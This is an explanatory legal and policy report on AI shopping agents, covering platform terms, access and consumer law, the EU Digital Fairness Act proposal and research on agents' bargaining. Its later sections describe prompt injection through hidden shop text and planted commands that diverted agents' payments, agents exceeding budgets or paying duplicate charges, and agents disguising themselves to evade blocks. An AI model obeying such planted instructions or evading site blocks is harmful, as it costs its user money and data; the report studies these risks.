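Amazon's agreement with professional sellers, as amended in March 2026, allows agents under certain conditions, probably because sellers have long used software to change prices and manage stock. Customers get a narrower licence, for "personal and non-commercial use". If Maya used an ordinary customer account to buy ten dishwashers for resale, Amazon could object to her purpose even if she placed the order by hand. eBay's ban covers both buyers and sellers.

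Sellers have more to lose than consumers when a platform closes their account, but they also have better procedural protection in the EU. A 2019 regulation generally requires platforms to give business users reasons and 30 days' notice before ending service to them. It gives consumers no equivalent right to notice.

### What a breach would cost the customer

Amazon is unlikely to sue Maya. A single dishwasher order causes it little measurable loss, and suing customers is bad publicity. Closing her account would be easier and could hurt her more, since she might lose access to her digital books, gift card balance and order history.

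In the EU and the UK, a customer could challenge a penalty for using an agent under the fairness test for consumer terms. A clear ban on agents is probably fair, because a shop may have good security reasons for it and customers can still buy things themselves. It would be harder for Amazon to defend closing an account without warning and keeping the gift card balance after one purchase by an agent, because a customer negotiating individually would be unlikely to agree to that.

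Breaking Amazon's terms would probably not make Maya a hacker under US law. In *Power Ventures*, the Ninth Circuit said that violating a website's terms of use is not enough by itself for liability under the CFAA. Maya is also allowed into her own account, and Amazon objects only to how she uses it. She could be at greater risk of liability if Amazon closed the account and she sent an agent back under another name. Goldman suggests that Amazon could bring claims against users, and the panel did not rule this out.

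She may not have read the terms. If her agent creates an account at a new shop, it may click "I agree" on terms that forbid agents. Under the tool theory of contract, the click counts as hers, so she is bound by a ban that her agent broke by agreeing to it. The agent could read the terms in a second and warn her, though agent suppliers have little commercial reason to add that warning.

A breach by Maya could also give Amazon a claim against the supplier. In California, a company can be liable if it knows about a contract and intentionally causes one party to break it, harming the other. After Amazon's letter and pop-ups, neither Perplexity nor Meta could say it didn't know about the terms. Amazon would have to prove that customers broke the terms, but it would not have to sue any customers. It would also have to show actual harm, which may be difficult if the agent pays full price for a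 dishwasher.

In *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) advise retailers to strengthen their terms of use. If many do, customers could face a different rule on every website. Goldman warns that people could then accidentally incur significant liability by not checking whether each site allows their software.

### Access rules in Europe

The Ninth Circuit's ruling does not apply to Maya in Europe, where the relevant laws are worded differently. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is an offence to cause a computer to perform any function in order to gain access to data, or to enable someone else to gain it, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Perplexity causes its own servers to perform functions whenever Maya shops. A British court might therefore focus less on who entered Amazon's site than on whether Amazon's permission to Maya extended to her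 software.

EU countries must criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right", at least when someone gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. An agent that logs in with Maya's own password has not obviously got past a security measure, but one that disguises itself to evade a block is more likely to have done so.

Website operators can also rely on contract law, as the CJEU confirmed in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation's website compared flights from low-cost airlines and charged customers a commission on bookings. To use Ryanair's website, PR Aviation had to tick a box accepting terms that banned automated data extraction for commercial purposes. It argued that the EU's law on databases gave it a right to use the flight data. The CJEU held that if that law did not protect Ryanair's data, it did not limit the restrictions Ryanair could impose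 by contract either, although national law might.

Ryanair's term applied only to commercial purposes, so the outcome for a personal agent would depend on whose purpose counts. Maya has a private purpose, a cheap flight for her holiday, but the agent's supplier may have a commercial one if it earns a transaction fee on the ticket. Her purpose is the one that counts under the AI Act, but a court interpreting Ryanair's term might look at the supplier's instead, especially if the supplier had accepted the terms itself or ran the agent on its own computers.

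### Should shops have the last word?

Amazon argues that apps buying from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. It compares agents to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. It also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and show customers products without considering their shopping history.

Amazon's comparison to delivery apps helps explain why a shop might want to choose whether to accept a customer's agent. If a delivery app gets an order wrong, the customer may blame the restaurant. A shop that sells to a careless agent may also have to handle the return and the complaint, even though the agent's supplier made the mistake.

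But Amazon also has an advertising business to protect. It earned $68 billion from adverts last year, according to TechSpot, and an agent that goes straight to the best dishwasher is unlikely to be swayed by them. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature purchases from other companies' websites for Amazon customers, and in January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking them.

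Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity because they were more worried about hacking law than about shopping. The Knight First Amendment Institute called the ruling "a win for user control" and for journalists and researchers who study online platforms. If a platform could bring a hacking claim over a tool it objected to, it could bring the same claim against people investigating it. That is a good reason to keep the CFAA narrow, but it doesn't show that a shop must serve every agent, and the institute doesn't claim that in its statement.

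Goldman argues that website owners need a way to keep out hostile software, but that they would be tempted to claim more power than they need. A rule based on specific harms might work better than admitting all agents or none. A shop could limit how often an agent requests pages or require it to identify itself, but let customers choose any agent that follows those rules.

Other laws limit a shop's freedom to refuse. A customer who cannot easily use a mouse or see a screen may rely on an agent as other people rely on a screen reader. In the UK, service providers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers, and a blanket ban on agents might breach that duty if those customers had no other workable way to shop. Competition law could also restrict a dominant marketplace that admitted its own agent while excluding rivals' agents. Amazon would argue that the need to protect passwords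 and payments justifies the difference, and a court would have to decide whether a less restrictive rule would protect them equally well.

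## Do consumer rights survive when software does the buying?

Most consumer rights still apply when an agent does the buying. EU consumer law protects people who act for purposes outside their trade, and Maya's purpose stays the same when software places the order. But some rules rely on a person reading a web page and clicking a button, so they work badly when no one does these things.

In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, calls EU consumer law "human-centric" for this reason. He wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input.

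How badly a rule works depends partly on how the agent reaches the shop. A browsing agent opens the shop's pages and clicks the same buttons a person would. Other agents exchange messages with the shop's software through an API (an interface for programs) and never encounter a button. Busch argues that complying with rules about buttons then becomes "structurally impossible".

### What the shop must tell her

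The Consumer Rights Directive requires an online shop to give the consumer a long list of information before a sale. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) mentions the total price, the duration of the contract and the conditions for ending it. The shop must also identify itself, describe the goods and explain the right to withdraw.

Maya's agent may read all of this in a second and tell her only that a dishwasher is coming on Thursday. The directive requires the shop to inform "the consumer", so she could argue that the shop never informed her. When a shop fails to explain the right to withdraw, the consumer gets up to twelve extra months to use it.

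Informing the agent is probably enough. Maya chose the agent, and the shop has no control over what the agent passes on to her. If she had sent her brother to buy the dishwasher, few people would expect the shop to telephone her as well. The shop must also send a confirmation with the same information by the time it delivers the goods, so Maya should have it in writing while she can still return the dishwasher. This protects her less if her agent also reads and files her email.

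Agents could make these rules work better. Critics have long complained that mandatory information overwhelms people. Agents don't have that problem, so Busch suggests that the law could require more detailed information in machine-readable form. The agent would then select what matters to its user. For Maya, that might be the machine's width and that it is louder than her old one.

This depends on the agent selecting honestly. If the supplier earns more from one brand, the agent might leave out the noise level, and Maya would be unlikely to notice. The shop would have given all the required information, but she would still have made a badly informed choice.

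Some purchases have further rules. Suppose Maya asks her agent for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel. EU law makes the "organiser" of a package holiday responsible for the whole trip, including the parts other companies provide. If the agent combines the flight and the hotel in one place, its supplier might count as the organiser, though it probably never meant to take on that role. Busch asks how such definitions apply to agents, for insurance as well as travel, but leaves the question open.

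### Who presses the button

Article 8(2) of the directive requires the consumer to "explicitly acknowledge" that an order means an obligation to pay. If the consumer orders by pressing a button, the shop must label it with words such as "order with obligation to pay". The consumer is not bound by the order if the shop does not meet these requirements.

Busch considers it unclear whether an agent can give this acknowledgement or a human must confirm separately. If only a human can, every shop that sells to an autonomous agent takes a serious risk, even if its button is correctly labelled, because a customer could keep the dishwasher for a month and then argue that she never agreed to pay for it.

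The rule is meant to ensure that people know when something costs money. Maya knew this when she told her agent to spend up to 600 euros without asking her. For a purchase within that limit, her instruction serves the same purpose as the button, only earlier. Busch wants the law to make clear that an agent may acknowledge the payment. He also expects consumer law to focus more on when a user sets up an agent and less on when the agent buys.

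Maya's earlier instruction is less convincing as an acknowledgement that she must pay if the agent takes on a different kind of obligation. Suppose she asks it to find a film for the evening, and it signs her up for a free trial that turns into a subscription at 12 euros a month. She had no reason to think about paying for anything. People sign up for such subscriptions by accident even without agents, and the button rule exists partly to prevent this. General permission to spend money should not count as acknowledging every future payment.

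If there is no button, the acknowledgement could be a required field in the agent's message, perhaps with the user's payment mandate attached. The shop would then have a record that Maya had agreed to pay up to 600 euros. If the order came to 1,100 euros, the record would show that she had not acknowledged the other 500.

### Fourteen days to change her mind

The right to withdraw works best when an agent does the buying, because it doesn't depend on who placed the order or why. A consumer who buys goods online can return them within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. The right exists because online buyers can't inspect goods before ordering, and the agent couldn't inspect the dishwasher either.

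The right to withdraw solves much of Maya's problem with the 1,100-euro dishwasher. If she withdraws in time, the shop must refund the price and the cost of standard delivery, but she normally pays to send the machine back. If return shipping costs 60 euros, she loses that much because of her agent's mistake and has the trouble of returning the machine. She may try it as she could in a shop, but if she washes dishes in it for a week, she may have to pay for the loss in value.

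The right to withdraw has exceptions, and these are where an agent can easily make an expensive mistake. Consumers generally can't withdraw from hotel bookings for particular dates, event tickets, airline tickets, fresh food or goods made to their specifications. If an agent orders a worktop cut to the wrong measurements, for example, the user can't return it, though they could return a dishwasher that doesn't fit. Users would be wise to have their agents ask before buying anything they can't return.

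Since June 2026, an online shop has also had to provide a withdrawal function, usually a button, throughout the withdrawal period. An agent that communicates only through an API can't use a button, so Busch raises the possibility of requiring a "withdrawal API" as well. Maya could then tell her agent to return the dishwasher, and the shop would have to accept the agent's withdrawal message.

Easier withdrawal could be costly for shops. In 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice let a man return two mattresses after he found them cheaper elsewhere and the seller refused to match the price. Few customers keep comparing prices after a purchase arrives. An agent could do it every day for two weeks and demand a discount whenever it found a lower price. It could also order three dishwashers and let Maya keep the one she liked best. The law already allows much of this, but shops may have been able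 to afford it partly because most customers didn't bother.

### Deceiving the buyer's software

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices. Courts usually ask how a practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. The practice must also be likely to lead that consumer to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

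These rules still protect Maya from her agent's supplier, because the supplier is a trader and she is the person it would be manipulating. Busch warns that an agent with access to someone's purchases, calendar and email could influence them far more precisely than an advert could. He thinks the existing duties to explain how a trader ranks products probably cover an agent's recommendations. It is less clear whether the EU's transparency rules for online platforms cover them, because an agent may not count as a platform.

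The shop might instead manipulate the agent. Many familiar tricks should work less well on an agent because they play on a shopper's emotions. A countdown clock is meant to make the shopper panic, and a button reading "No thanks, I like paying more" is meant to embarrass them. Busch thinks it plausible that agents resist such tricks better than people do, but says more research is needed.

Other tricks work only on software. A shop could alter a photograph in a way that people don't notice but that makes an agent misidentify the product. It could also hide text in a page telling agents to buy the most expensive model or to send the shop their users' personal data. Busch calls these "agentic dark patterns", after the established term for manipulative design.

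The average consumer test fits poorly here because someone looking at the page would not see the hidden text and so would not be misled by it. A shop could argue that the page deceives no consumer. *Custobots and consumer law* (Malloch and Rust, 2026) asks whether tests "designed with human behaviour in mind" will remain appropriate once customers and merchants both use agents.

That defence should fail even under the present law. Maya bought a machine she would not otherwise have bought, because the shop interfered with how she shops. If the shop had lied to her brother while he was shopping for her, the harm to her would have been the same. But a court would have to accept that an agent's choice counts as the consumer's decision, so a clear rule would be safer.

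Busch wants the rules on unfair practices to cover the manipulation of agents as well as people. One test would be whether the shop gave the software false information or tried to override its user's instructions. This would be easier to apply than asking what would deceive an average agent, because agents run on different models, suppliers update them often, and a picture that fools one may not fool another. Hidden text alone would not be a breach, since websites also use it for harmless purposes, such as describing pictures to blind visitors.

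### If the agent is an expert

One objection is that consumers with good agents don't need all this protection. Consumer law helps people who are busy, badly informed and easily rushed, but an agent can read every contract term and compare a hundred shops. If enough customers used such agents, shops might have to compete on returns policies as they now do on price, and some mandatory rules would become an unnecessary expense.

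Busch accepts part of this. He expects detailed rules about the wording, size and position of buttons to lose much of their value as agents use APIs. He thinks the standards behind those rules will matter more, because consumers must still consent to pay and traders still must not distort their choices.

An agent's expertise also doesn't help with every problem. If every shop excludes the same kind of liability, an agent that finds the exclusion can only advise Maya not to buy a dishwasher. It can't tell her how the machine will sound in her kitchen, either. Many people will keep shopping for themselves or use a cheap agent that makes mistakes, and a shop often can't tell which kind of customer it has. It seems reasonable to relax rules that exist only because people read slowly, but not the right to return goods or the protection against unfair terms.

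The agent's expertise may also serve someone other than Maya. A marketplace that provides an agent has an incentive to make it recommend the marketplace's own products, and a provider that earns commissions has an incentive to make it recommend the sellers who pay them. The better the agent understands Maya, the more effectively it could steer her toward those sellers' products. The European Law Institute's model rules would require suppliers to disclose such conflicts of interest, and Busch suggests going further with duties of "loyalty by design".

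### What Busch proposes

Busch wants the EU to start by updating its official guidance on existing consumer law and filling the most serious gaps, rather than rewriting the law. He says it is unclear whether contracts made through agents are valid, how an agent can acknowledge a payment, and what protects the agent from manipulation. Until the law settles these questions, he argues, companies can't confidently offer agents, nor can consumers use them with confidence.

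Busch puts the contract's validity first because everything else depends on it. The model laws and American statutes on automated contracts already point towards enforcing them, but EU consumer law provides little guidance on who bears the risk when an agent exceeds its limit. Busch leaves open how to divide that risk between the consumer, the supplier and the shop.

His second step, which he calls "compliance by protocol", would build legal duties into the technical standards that agents use. In a dishwasher purchase, it might work like this:

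1. The shop's software sends the price, the seller's identity and the withdrawal terms in required fields.
2. Maya's agent checks the offer against her instructions and sends the acknowledgement of payment.
3. The system rejects the order if any required field is empty.
4. The order record includes an address to which the agent can send a withdrawal or a complaint.

Compliance would then be largely automatic, because a shop that left out the withdrawal terms could not complete a sale. But software can check that a shop has entered a dishwasher's width, not that the width is correct. Technology and payment companies also design many of these protocols, so they would decide in detail how consumer law works. Busch advises waiting until it is clearer which standards will survive, so the existing rules for web pages will matter for some time.

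Busch would also match the rules to how independently an agent acts. If Maya approves each purchase, showing her the important facts may be enough, since she can catch a mistake. If she doesn't, he would require stronger safeguards in the agent's design. These might include a "circuit-breaker" that makes the agent ask her before it spends more than a certain amount or buys certain kinds of product.

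Where the agent is built in also matters. An agent inside a marketplace may favour the marketplace's products, while an independent agent deals with many shops, which makes it harder to work out who is liable. Busch is most concerned about agents in operating systems, because one company could control almost everything a person buys. Apple and Microsoft, which both make operating systems, supported the paper, but that doesn't seem to have softened this point.

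He thinks waiting is now a greater risk than adopting early rules that may suit the technology badly. The EU regulated online platforms only after a few companies had become very large, which made regulating them harder. Without new rules, he warns, some suppliers might avoid Europe, while others might ignore the gaps in the law and leave people who use agents with less protection than people who shop for themselves.

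### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, four months after Busch's paper appeared, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, COM(2026) 1100, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and add new rules for digital markets. A year earlier, Osborne Clarke reported, the Commission had only asked in a consultation whether automated contracting needed "specific measures", without suggesting any. The proposal contains two articles on automated contracting.

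According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, the proposed rules cover software that can make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without human intervention. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that this definition is separate from the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it could include a simple program that reorders washing powder, and that it applies even if the user approves each purchase.

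Under Article 26, any trader that offers such software to consumers must have them choose a setting when they first use it:

- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- The agent asks only about certain contracts, according to criteria that the consumer sets, such as a maximum price.
- The agent never asks.

The consumer can change the setting at any time. When the agent does ask, it must first show her important information such as the price and the seller's identity. According to the proposal's recitals, a consumer does not waive her rights by using an agent, even on the most autonomous setting.

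That third setting is also relevant to the payment button rule. It would make little sense for EU law to let Maya choose an agent that never asks and then treat its purchases as unacknowledged. But the button rule is in the Consumer Rights Directive, not the law that the new regulation would replace. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a companion proposal, COM(2026) 1110, would amend the Consumer Rights Directive and the EU's electronic privacy rules to simplify them. That proposal would be the most natural place for an explicit rule on how agents acknowledge payments.

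The strictest part of Article 26 concerns conflicts of interest. If the supplier receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if she has told it never to ask. Legal 500 describes this as an agent's duty of loyalty "written as a product specification".

This could affect Muse considerably, because Meta hopes to pay for it with transaction fees. If such a fee counts as payment for proposing a contract, Muse would have to ask Maya before every purchase that earned one. Meta could object that charging all shops the same fee gives it no reason to have Muse favor any of them. But the fee would still give Meta a reason to have Muse recommend buying a new dishwasher instead of repairing the old one. Suppliers that charge their users a subscription would have an advantage,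 since their agents could buy without asking.

The proposal meets some of Busch's requests better than others.

| What Busch asked for | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Settle whether agents' contracts are valid | Treat agents as able to conclude contracts, while the Commission works on model contract terms separately |
| Clarify how agents acknowledge payments | Let consumers decide in advance which contracts to confirm |
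| Protect agents from manipulation | Ban interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate "consumers", which might not cover tricks aimed at software |
| Build duties into protocols | Ease information duties where both sides use automated systems |
| Require more safeguards when no human checks | Let consumers set their own limits, but require confirmation when the supplier has a conflict of interest |
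| Distinguish between kinds of agent | Apply Article 26 to shops' own assistants and independent agents alike |

The ban on deceptive interfaces might still protect agents. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog quotes the ban, which also covers designs likely to "materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers". Hidden text that makes Maya's agent buy the wrong dishwasher arguably distorts what she buys, even though she never sees the text. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding a few words about software acting for a consumer.

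Easing the information duties could help or harm consumers. Dropping formatting rules would do little harm when no human is reading. But if a shop could send an agent less information than it must give a person, Maya would learn less because she had delegated the purchase, which is the opposite of what Busch wants.

Article 26 also excludes financial services, so Maya would not get the three settings for an agent that takes out a loan or changes her insurance. Other EU laws regulate those contracts, but a mistake with a loan or an insurance policy can cost far more than a dishwasher.

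The Commission is handling contract validity mainly through non-binding work. According to its page *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group has been helping it since July 2026 to develop model contract terms and guidance on choosing an AI contracting system. The project aims mainly to reduce risks for small businesses. Model terms can help companies that adopt them, but they don't settle how a court should treat Maya if her shop didn't adopt them.

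### Reactions and enforcement

Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) gave early reactions to the proposal in *Digitalregeln*. Busch called it the biggest reform of consumer law in 20 years and singled out the rules on shopping agents as especially important. He is close to the proposal himself, because he belongs to the Commission's expert group on AI contracting, and Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment cites his work. Busch hopes the disclosure rule will stop agents from becoming "double agents".

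He also pointed out a gap in the new subscription rules. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirmed this at the end, but a one-euro trial would not have this protection. The rule would also lose much of its value if Maya's agent could confirm without telling her.

Others were less enthusiastic. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcomed many of the ideas but left open whether the proposal adequately protects people who use AI agents. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group EDRi, objected that the package as a whole still leaves too much work to users. The agent rules are open to this criticism, because a choice of settings on first use protects only people who think about it. Many will probably pick whichever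 option lets them start shopping soonest.

The consumer federation BEUC had wanted clearer rules on AI contracting and an updated EU definition of the average consumer (BEUC, *Towards the Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Industry groups opposed the proposal for other reasons. The technology association CCIA complained that it duplicates existing law after the Commission had promised to cut red tape (Peters, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). That complaint is weak for shopping agents, since no existing EU law requires them to ask the consumer before making a purchase that involves a conflict of interest.

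If the proposal passes, breaking the agent rules would automatically count as an unfair practice. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The rules would cover any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. But the European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply only 12 months after it enters into force. Until then, Maya has to rely on the older laws.

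### Shopping from London

The UK has similar rules but no proposal like Article 26. According to Malloch and Rust, the CMA starts from the position that consumer law applies whether a person or a bot makes the decision.

CMS's *AI shopping agents* explains how two main laws would apply to these agents. One, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, bans unfair commercial practices and is broad enough to cover an agent's supplier. If an agent offers to buy a particular coffee machine for £200, it must also give its user information such as the seller's identity and any right to cancel. Omitting this can be a breach even if nobody suffers harm. Failing to mention that a seller has paid for the recommendation can also be a breach if this is likely to affect the purchase. UK law therefore already covers part of what Article 26 would require, though it doesn't force an agent to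 stop and ask.

The Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 contain the British versions of the information duties, the payment button and the 14-day right to cancel. They bind the shop but not the supplier, which can put the shop in a difficult position because the supplier designs the screen where the customer approves the purchase. CMS thinks a supplier might commit an unfair practice if its design prevents shops from following the regulations.

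CMS finds the law most uncertain when a user gives only general instructions and never approves the final product. CMS suggests it might be acceptable for the shop to inform only the agent, as it might inform a personal assistant shopping for someone else. The same answer makes sense in the EU, but no British or EU court has clearly settled the question.

### When a trader's agent pretends to shop for a consumer

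Businesses can also be deceived about who is buying. Suppose an appliance dealer tells its agent to pose as a private customer's agent and buy ten dishwashers at a household discount. The dealer plans to resell them and return any that don't sell within 14 days.

Consumer law gives the shop little help, because its rules on misleading practices protect consumers. The EU bans traders from falsely presenting themselves as consumers, but only in their dealings with consumers. The shop must rely mainly on contract law and the law on false statements.

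The dealer does not gain consumer rights by pretending to be a consumer. Those rights depend on the actual purpose of the purchase, so the shop can refuse to take the dishwashers back unless its own terms allow returns. If the false claim persuaded the shop to give the discount, the shop may be able to cancel the sale or recover its loss. The dealer would struggle to blame the agent for the lie, since the dealer told it to pose as a private buyer.

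The shop's case is harder if the dealer gave no such instruction and the agent claimed to be shopping for a household to get a better price. The dealer could then deny intending to deceive. In England, the shop could still claim damages for a false statement that led it into the contract, unless the dealer had reasonable grounds to believe the statement was true. A dealer buying stock for resale could hardly have such grounds, but the claim would also depend on a court treating the agent's statement as the dealer's own.

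Proof is likely to be the shop's main problem. An order from the dealer's agent may look exactly like one from Maya's, particularly if it gives a person's name and a home address. In the UK, the shop must also prove that the buyer isn't a consumer, unless the buyer is a company, which can never be one. If the shop asks buyers to state their purpose at checkout, it would at least be able to rely later on a dealer's false answer. It should not demand so much evidence that honest customers can't use their rights.

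## How well do agents represent the people they bargain for?

The law often holds Maya to what her agent does, which is easier to justify if the agent usually does what she asked. The best current agents rarely break a clear spending limit. Agents are less reliable at getting a good deal within the limit, and how well they do depends heavily on which model the supplier chose. In experiments, most people failed to notice when an agent had bargained badly for them or steered them. It therefore seems fair to hold Maya to the limit she sets, but much less fair to blame her for how the agent bargains below it.

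### How often agents break a clear limit

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real electronics, vehicles and properties. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Each pair negotiated over each product with five different budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price, for a total of about 20,000 negotiations. The researchers told the buyer to reject any deal above its budget.

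The share of cases in which buyers broke that rule ranged from 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. No buyer broke it when the budget was at or above the retail price. Maya's first instruction is the harder kind, because her limit of 600 euros was below the shop's asking price of 640. OpenAI's o3 was the strongest bargainer overall, but it exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini.

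Newer models have since replaced all nine. In the closest test of current ones, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each. The agents bought data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest, and made tiny payments in a digital currency, often of a cent or less. Of the 960 runs, 119 (12%) contained a payment or budget error. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no such errors, and each passed 79 of its 80 tasks. A model that makes no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks could still have a true error rate of a few per cent, which would matter for a product with millions of users.

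Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an agent can stay within Maya's budget and still waste her money. Most failed runs involved paying twice for the same data or paying more than the list price, and exceeding the budget is not among the main causes of failure they list. When a seller asked for a second payment, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all nine, even though Sonnet had passed every task in the group on working within a budget.

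Spending limits are harder to respect when a purchase involves several items. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tested 22 agent configurations on 291 tasks that required filling a basket and applying coupons. When the user set a maximum, 85% of baskets complied, but only 49% fell within the intended range when the user asked to spend "around" a certain amount, often because the agent spent too little. The agents seem to have read "around 600" as "at most 600", a fairly harmless misreading.

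These results favour making the supplier responsible when an agent breaks a numerical limit. Ordinary software can compare a price with a limit before payment, so a supplier need not rely on the language model to obey it. Maya cannot add that check to someone else's product. Other limits, such as "it must fit under my counter", need more judgement, but a supplier can have a second model check them. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a design in which a cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If that model finds too little support for the purchase, the agent has to ask before buying.

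A repeat charge is different because it starts with a dishonest request. The seller should refund the money, but a seller who has disappeared won't. The supplier again had a better chance than Maya of preventing the loss, because it could have checked the agent's own receipts.

### Poor choices within the limit

An agent with a clear instruction may still have a lot of discretion. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop with eight products on a page and tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the request specified a budget, colour or brand that only one product met, the models almost always chose that product. The researchers then asked for a good product "for a typical person" and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and badges. Each model made nearly 4,000 choices across eight kinds of product, from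 toothpaste to washing machines.

A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label slightly reduced that chance.

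Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference. But when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Maya could give the same instruction in May and June and get a different washing machine, without anyone telling her that the agent had changed, so it would be odd to treat the agent's preference for a row as hers.

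It would also be hard to blame the shop, since writing honest descriptions with agents in mind is ordinary marketing. Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agents, without inventing any features. The product's share of sales rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average, though most individual rewrites had no significant effect.

Agents can also stop looking too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly Microsoft researchers, simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 restaurants or building contractors. They tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran each experiment five times. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third.

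Customers did worse when their agents had more businesses to choose from, and the researchers think a habit of accepting early offers may be part of the reason. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 44% with GPT-5, which the researchers had set to reason as little as possible. If Maya's agent accepts the first dishwasher at 595 euros, it has obeyed her, but she may have missed a better machine from a shop with slower software.

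Bansal and colleagues also let businesses cheat. Some claimed false awards, some spread scare stories about competitors, and some planted commands to the agents in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the planted commands often diverted all of these models' payments to the cheating business. That business should bear the loss, but a supplier that runs a model known to be vulnerable to such commands would also have to justify using it.

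Research from 2026 suggests that related weaknesses persisted in later models:

- Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get better terms. The opening offers largely determined the deal.
- *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7. They got less out of a negotiation when the other side gave informative cues, and their high rate of closing deals hid this.
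- *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge because of a marketing cue, and found that shopping agents still had a strong preference for whatever came first.

### The supplier's model or the user's instructions

The best evidence about real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Each employee had a $100 budget, and the agents traded on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

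Anthropic ran the same market three more times. In two of the four runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so buyers with the weaker agent overpaid by roughly 12% of that price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

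Zhu and colleagues found a smaller penalty for buyers. Against a strong seller, weak models paid 1% to 2% more than a strong buyer did. That comparison rests on only 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, and the average payment was above $1.4 million, so expensive property must have dominated it and it provides little evidence about purchases like dishwashers. The seller's model also mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If that holds for current models, Maya's choice of agent may matter less than the shop's.

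The same pattern appears in trade between businesses. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that, in supply chain bargaining, more capable models created more value and were better at avoiding contracts that would lose money. Overall, the agents reached agreement 99% of the time and captured 95% of the possible gains. After accounting for the cost of delay, they kept only 66%, compared with the 96% that ideally rational bargainers would have kept.

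Instructions about bargaining style made little difference in Anthropic's market. People who asked for aggressive bargaining did not sell significantly more, get significantly higher prices or pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers did receive about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had given their agents higher asking prices.

Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), by contrast, found in the experiments for *Agentic Interactions* that who had designed an agent mattered as much as the information or code it shared with other agents, and often more. They call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and find that it varies considerably between people. *HAS-Bench* (2026) supports this, though its users were simulated. With the same model and task, the success rate in bargaining varied by 63 percentage points depending on how the user behaved.

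The interviews may explain part of this disagreement. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude asked people questions and their answers became the agent's instructions, so people who would have written poor instructions got help. If so, a supplier can make up for some of its users' lack of skill by asking good questions. It then has less excuse when an agent fails because a user left something out, particularly something as predictable as the width of a dishwasher.

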